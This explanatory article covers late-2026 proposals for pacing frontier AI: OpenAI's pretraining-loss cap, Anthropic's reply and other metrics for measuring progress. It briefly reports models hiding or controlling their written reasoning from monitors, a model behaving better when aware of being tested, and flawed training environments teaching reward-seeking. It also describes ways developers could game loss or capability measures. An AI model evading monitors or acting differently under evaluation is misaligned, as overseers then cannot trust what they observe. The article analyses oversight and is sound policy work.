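On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for making perplexity a shared measure across the industry. He published the loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5. He acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that.

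OpenAI's loss on its main test set was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.7, a perplexity of about 2, though he doesn't know what they will be.

OpenAI may get there soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model is already at 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model, around February 2027, and 0.68 after about four months, around March.

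Pachocki wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior" reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Overseers using chain-of-thought monitoring read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and he expects this to work less well as models improve. Once researchers reached the milestone, companies could move to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

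This design has an advantage over a fixed delay because the limit lifts when the safety work is finished. The danger thresholds in companies' safety frameworks depend on tests for particular dangers, whereas a limit on loss could stop a company before anyone knew what its next model could do. Companies can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and loss doesn't saturate as benchmarks do when models get nearly everything right.

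Pachocki himself acknowledges that comparing companies is hard, that a loss figure doesn't show what to test for, that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Yudkowsky put the second problem more sharply, writing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. If he is right, companies can't set the limit just below a known danger, so they can only set it near their current level and stop there. That is reasonable if models are already improving faster than the methods for monitoring them.

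### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

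Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress since 2024. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his post, gives the figures:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
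|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. Open-weight models with the same base-model perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it is, and companies under a cap would presumably put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers in this sample did.

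Kaplan's next concern is cheating. A company under a cap wants its loss to look high, and it has almost nothing to lose by making the figure worse, because customers don't pay for low loss. Developers could raise the measured loss without necessarily weakening the finished product by changing the last phase of pretraining, adding a second training objective, or letting the format of the test text differ from what the model was trained on.

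Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a capable model that never writes the letter Z. A model that gives a token zero probability has infinite loss whenever that token comes up. Suppose a company instead trains its model to give every token containing a Z a probability of one in a billion, and such tokens make up one in 300 of the test text. Each one adds about 20.7 to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by about 0.07, enough to hide more than five months of OpenAI's recent progress. An auditor would catch this trick easily, but would find it much harder to tell whether an unusual training objective is an evasion or a real improvement.

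The third drawback is the most disputed. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, an approach he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model is rewarded, and a mistake in one of them can teach the model to pursue high scores for their own sake. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

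Kaplan also compared four Claude models that went through the same post-training process. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, the smallest (Haiku 5.5) scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and the strongest (Fable 5.2) scored 2.67. He calls the result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was the most aware of being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also shows only that stronger base models did better under similar reinforcement learning, and doesn't test his worry that a weaker one would get worse if a company trained it harder.

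OpenAI, however, found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so stronger pretraining may make them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 could control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models. He replies that the models that monitor them will get stronger too. This is possible, but a stronger monitor doesn't help much if the model it monitors doesn't write down its reasoning.

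### What each company would track

Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and also tracking how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would test the strongest internal models before release. They could take these measurements during the waiting period that Amodei had just announced.

Despite their argument, both companies want to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, have now published their loss curves, and have promised to admit embedded evaluators. Pachocki proposes basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not on loss alone. The companies disagree about which measure should come first and whether stronger pretraining or heavier reinforcement learning is the greater danger.

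Kaplan is right that loss alone would make a bad limit, but a single number is much easier to enforce than four. If capability rises while monitoring also improves, somebody has to decide whether the company may continue, and two companies could interpret the same results differently. A cap on loss avoids that ambiguity, though it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The AI Futures Project supports the cap because a flawed standard can be a starting point for a better one. Larsen and colleagues still think other proposals would work better, and that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They would also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki doesn't name one.

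Larsen and colleagues are more worried about an overhang, meaning progress that companies make but can't yet use. If a cap holds for a year while researchers keep finding better training methods, a company can apply a year of discoveries at once when it lifts. A thief or a company that breaks the agreement can apply them before then. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. They would reduce it by also limiting research on pretraining methods, though such research is harder to police than a training run.

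### Other measures, and how to cheat on them

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the main alternative to loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The model's predicted score follows an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))). With a slope of 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model four units better scores 98%. Beyond that, scores barely differ between strong models. By fitting about 40 benchmarks and 200 models together, Ho and colleagues could compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

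The index covers what a model can do after reinforcement learning, so it avoids the biggest weakness of pretraining loss as a measure. But its benchmarks are tidier than real work, and developers can train for them. Results also depend on how testers run a model. In Kaplan's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which favours Claude.

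Kaplan argues that the index is hard to cheat on, because a company that wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie. This argument works for models on sale, but less well for a model that stays inside the company, where a low score loses no customers. The company could test it with fewer tools or less time to think, then give its researchers the full version. Outsiders would need to run the tests themselves, on the same version the staff use.

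In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three further measures: how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude makes consequential decisions under human supervision, such as which direction to take the research. Previously, a person would have made those decisions with Claude's help.

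That is a very large change in six months, and the share is more direct evidence about recursive self-improvement than loss or benchmarks are. But Claude models did the rating, and the line between helping and leading is a matter of judgement. A company could lower the figure by having an engineer approve each of the model's decisions without really considering it. The share could also rise without any increase in speed if the AI took over work that people had been doing just as fast.

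Computing power is easier to count. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips, but also has to know what they are used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. This would give companies a reason to relabel that work as safety or product development, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss any that matters. A limit that covered everything a company does would be the hardest to evade, but it would also restrict safety research.

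The size of a single training run has become a poor measure. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, 机器之心 reports. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Kaplan thinks training methods have improved so fast that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a run, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

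### Whether the frontier slowed

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the increase.

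METR had about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed Anthropic's staff. This is much better access than outsiders usually get, but Anthropic supplied the data. Progress is also easiest to see on well-specified tasks, and models may be improving more slowly at deciding what to research.

METR's separate estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is less certain, because measuring that directly would require observing the company doing the same work without AI. The study also didn't test Amodei's call to slow down. About four of the 11 weeks came before his essay of 12 September, and the study compared those 11 weeks with the year before.

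Kaplan's figures allow a rough check. The dates are those on Anthropic's charts, and the internal models remained unreleased in early December.

| Date | Best public Claude model listed | Its score | Internal model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

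Public Claude models gained about 1.3 points a month between June 2024 and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. The rate then rose to about 1.9 points a month and stayed there, both up to Fable 5 in June 2026 and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in November. The internal models have moved further ahead of the public ones. The November gap equals more than three and a half months of progress at the current public rate, so someone watching only public releases could miss an acceleration inside the company.

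Three internal models are too few to show whether progress slowed. Their scores rose 6 points between August and September and 4.5 in the two months after that. But the chart gives only months, so the first interval could have lasted anything from a day to two months, and the second from one month to three. It is also unclear whether a point at 180 represents as much progress as a point at 130.

The data on OpenAI also point to faster progress, though the speed-up began in February, long before the calls to slow down. Mowshowitz's commentary on the figures, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress then came from post-training. He relays the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the sudden bend in the curve is an artefact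 of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its test set is small. METR also found that capability scores had sped up much less than loss, so a sevenfold speed-up on one measure doesn't mean that overall progress sped up that much.

A measure can also miss a real pause, as OpenAI's curve does. The curve tracks pretraining loss, so it doesn't show the weeks after the Hugging Face attack when the company stopped reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

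Independent tests of public models don't show a slowdown either. On 20 November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which also concludes that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Release dates show no slowdown either. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 48 days after Opus 5.5, the company's shortest gap between major announcements since April. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in the summer but released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

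The frontier had not visibly slowed by early December 2026, and progress inside Anthropic was probably faster than a year before. This doesn't show that the September promises were empty, because companies had begun work on the autumn's models before anyone made the promises. Anthropic postponed its next training run only on 30 November. Progress might also have been even faster without OpenAI's halts and the new monitoring, but trend lines can't show whether it would have been.

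Twelve weeks is also a short time to detect a change. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. A slowdown of 10% or 20% would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation between models, and even the longer waiting periods Amodei wants might produce no more than that at first. The companies could provide better data soonest because they have the newest models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, plans to watch in 2027 how much model development AI does and whether anyone is getting better at monitoring it. Regular figures on both from every leading company, using the same definitions and checked by an outsider, would reveal a slowdown months before release dates did.
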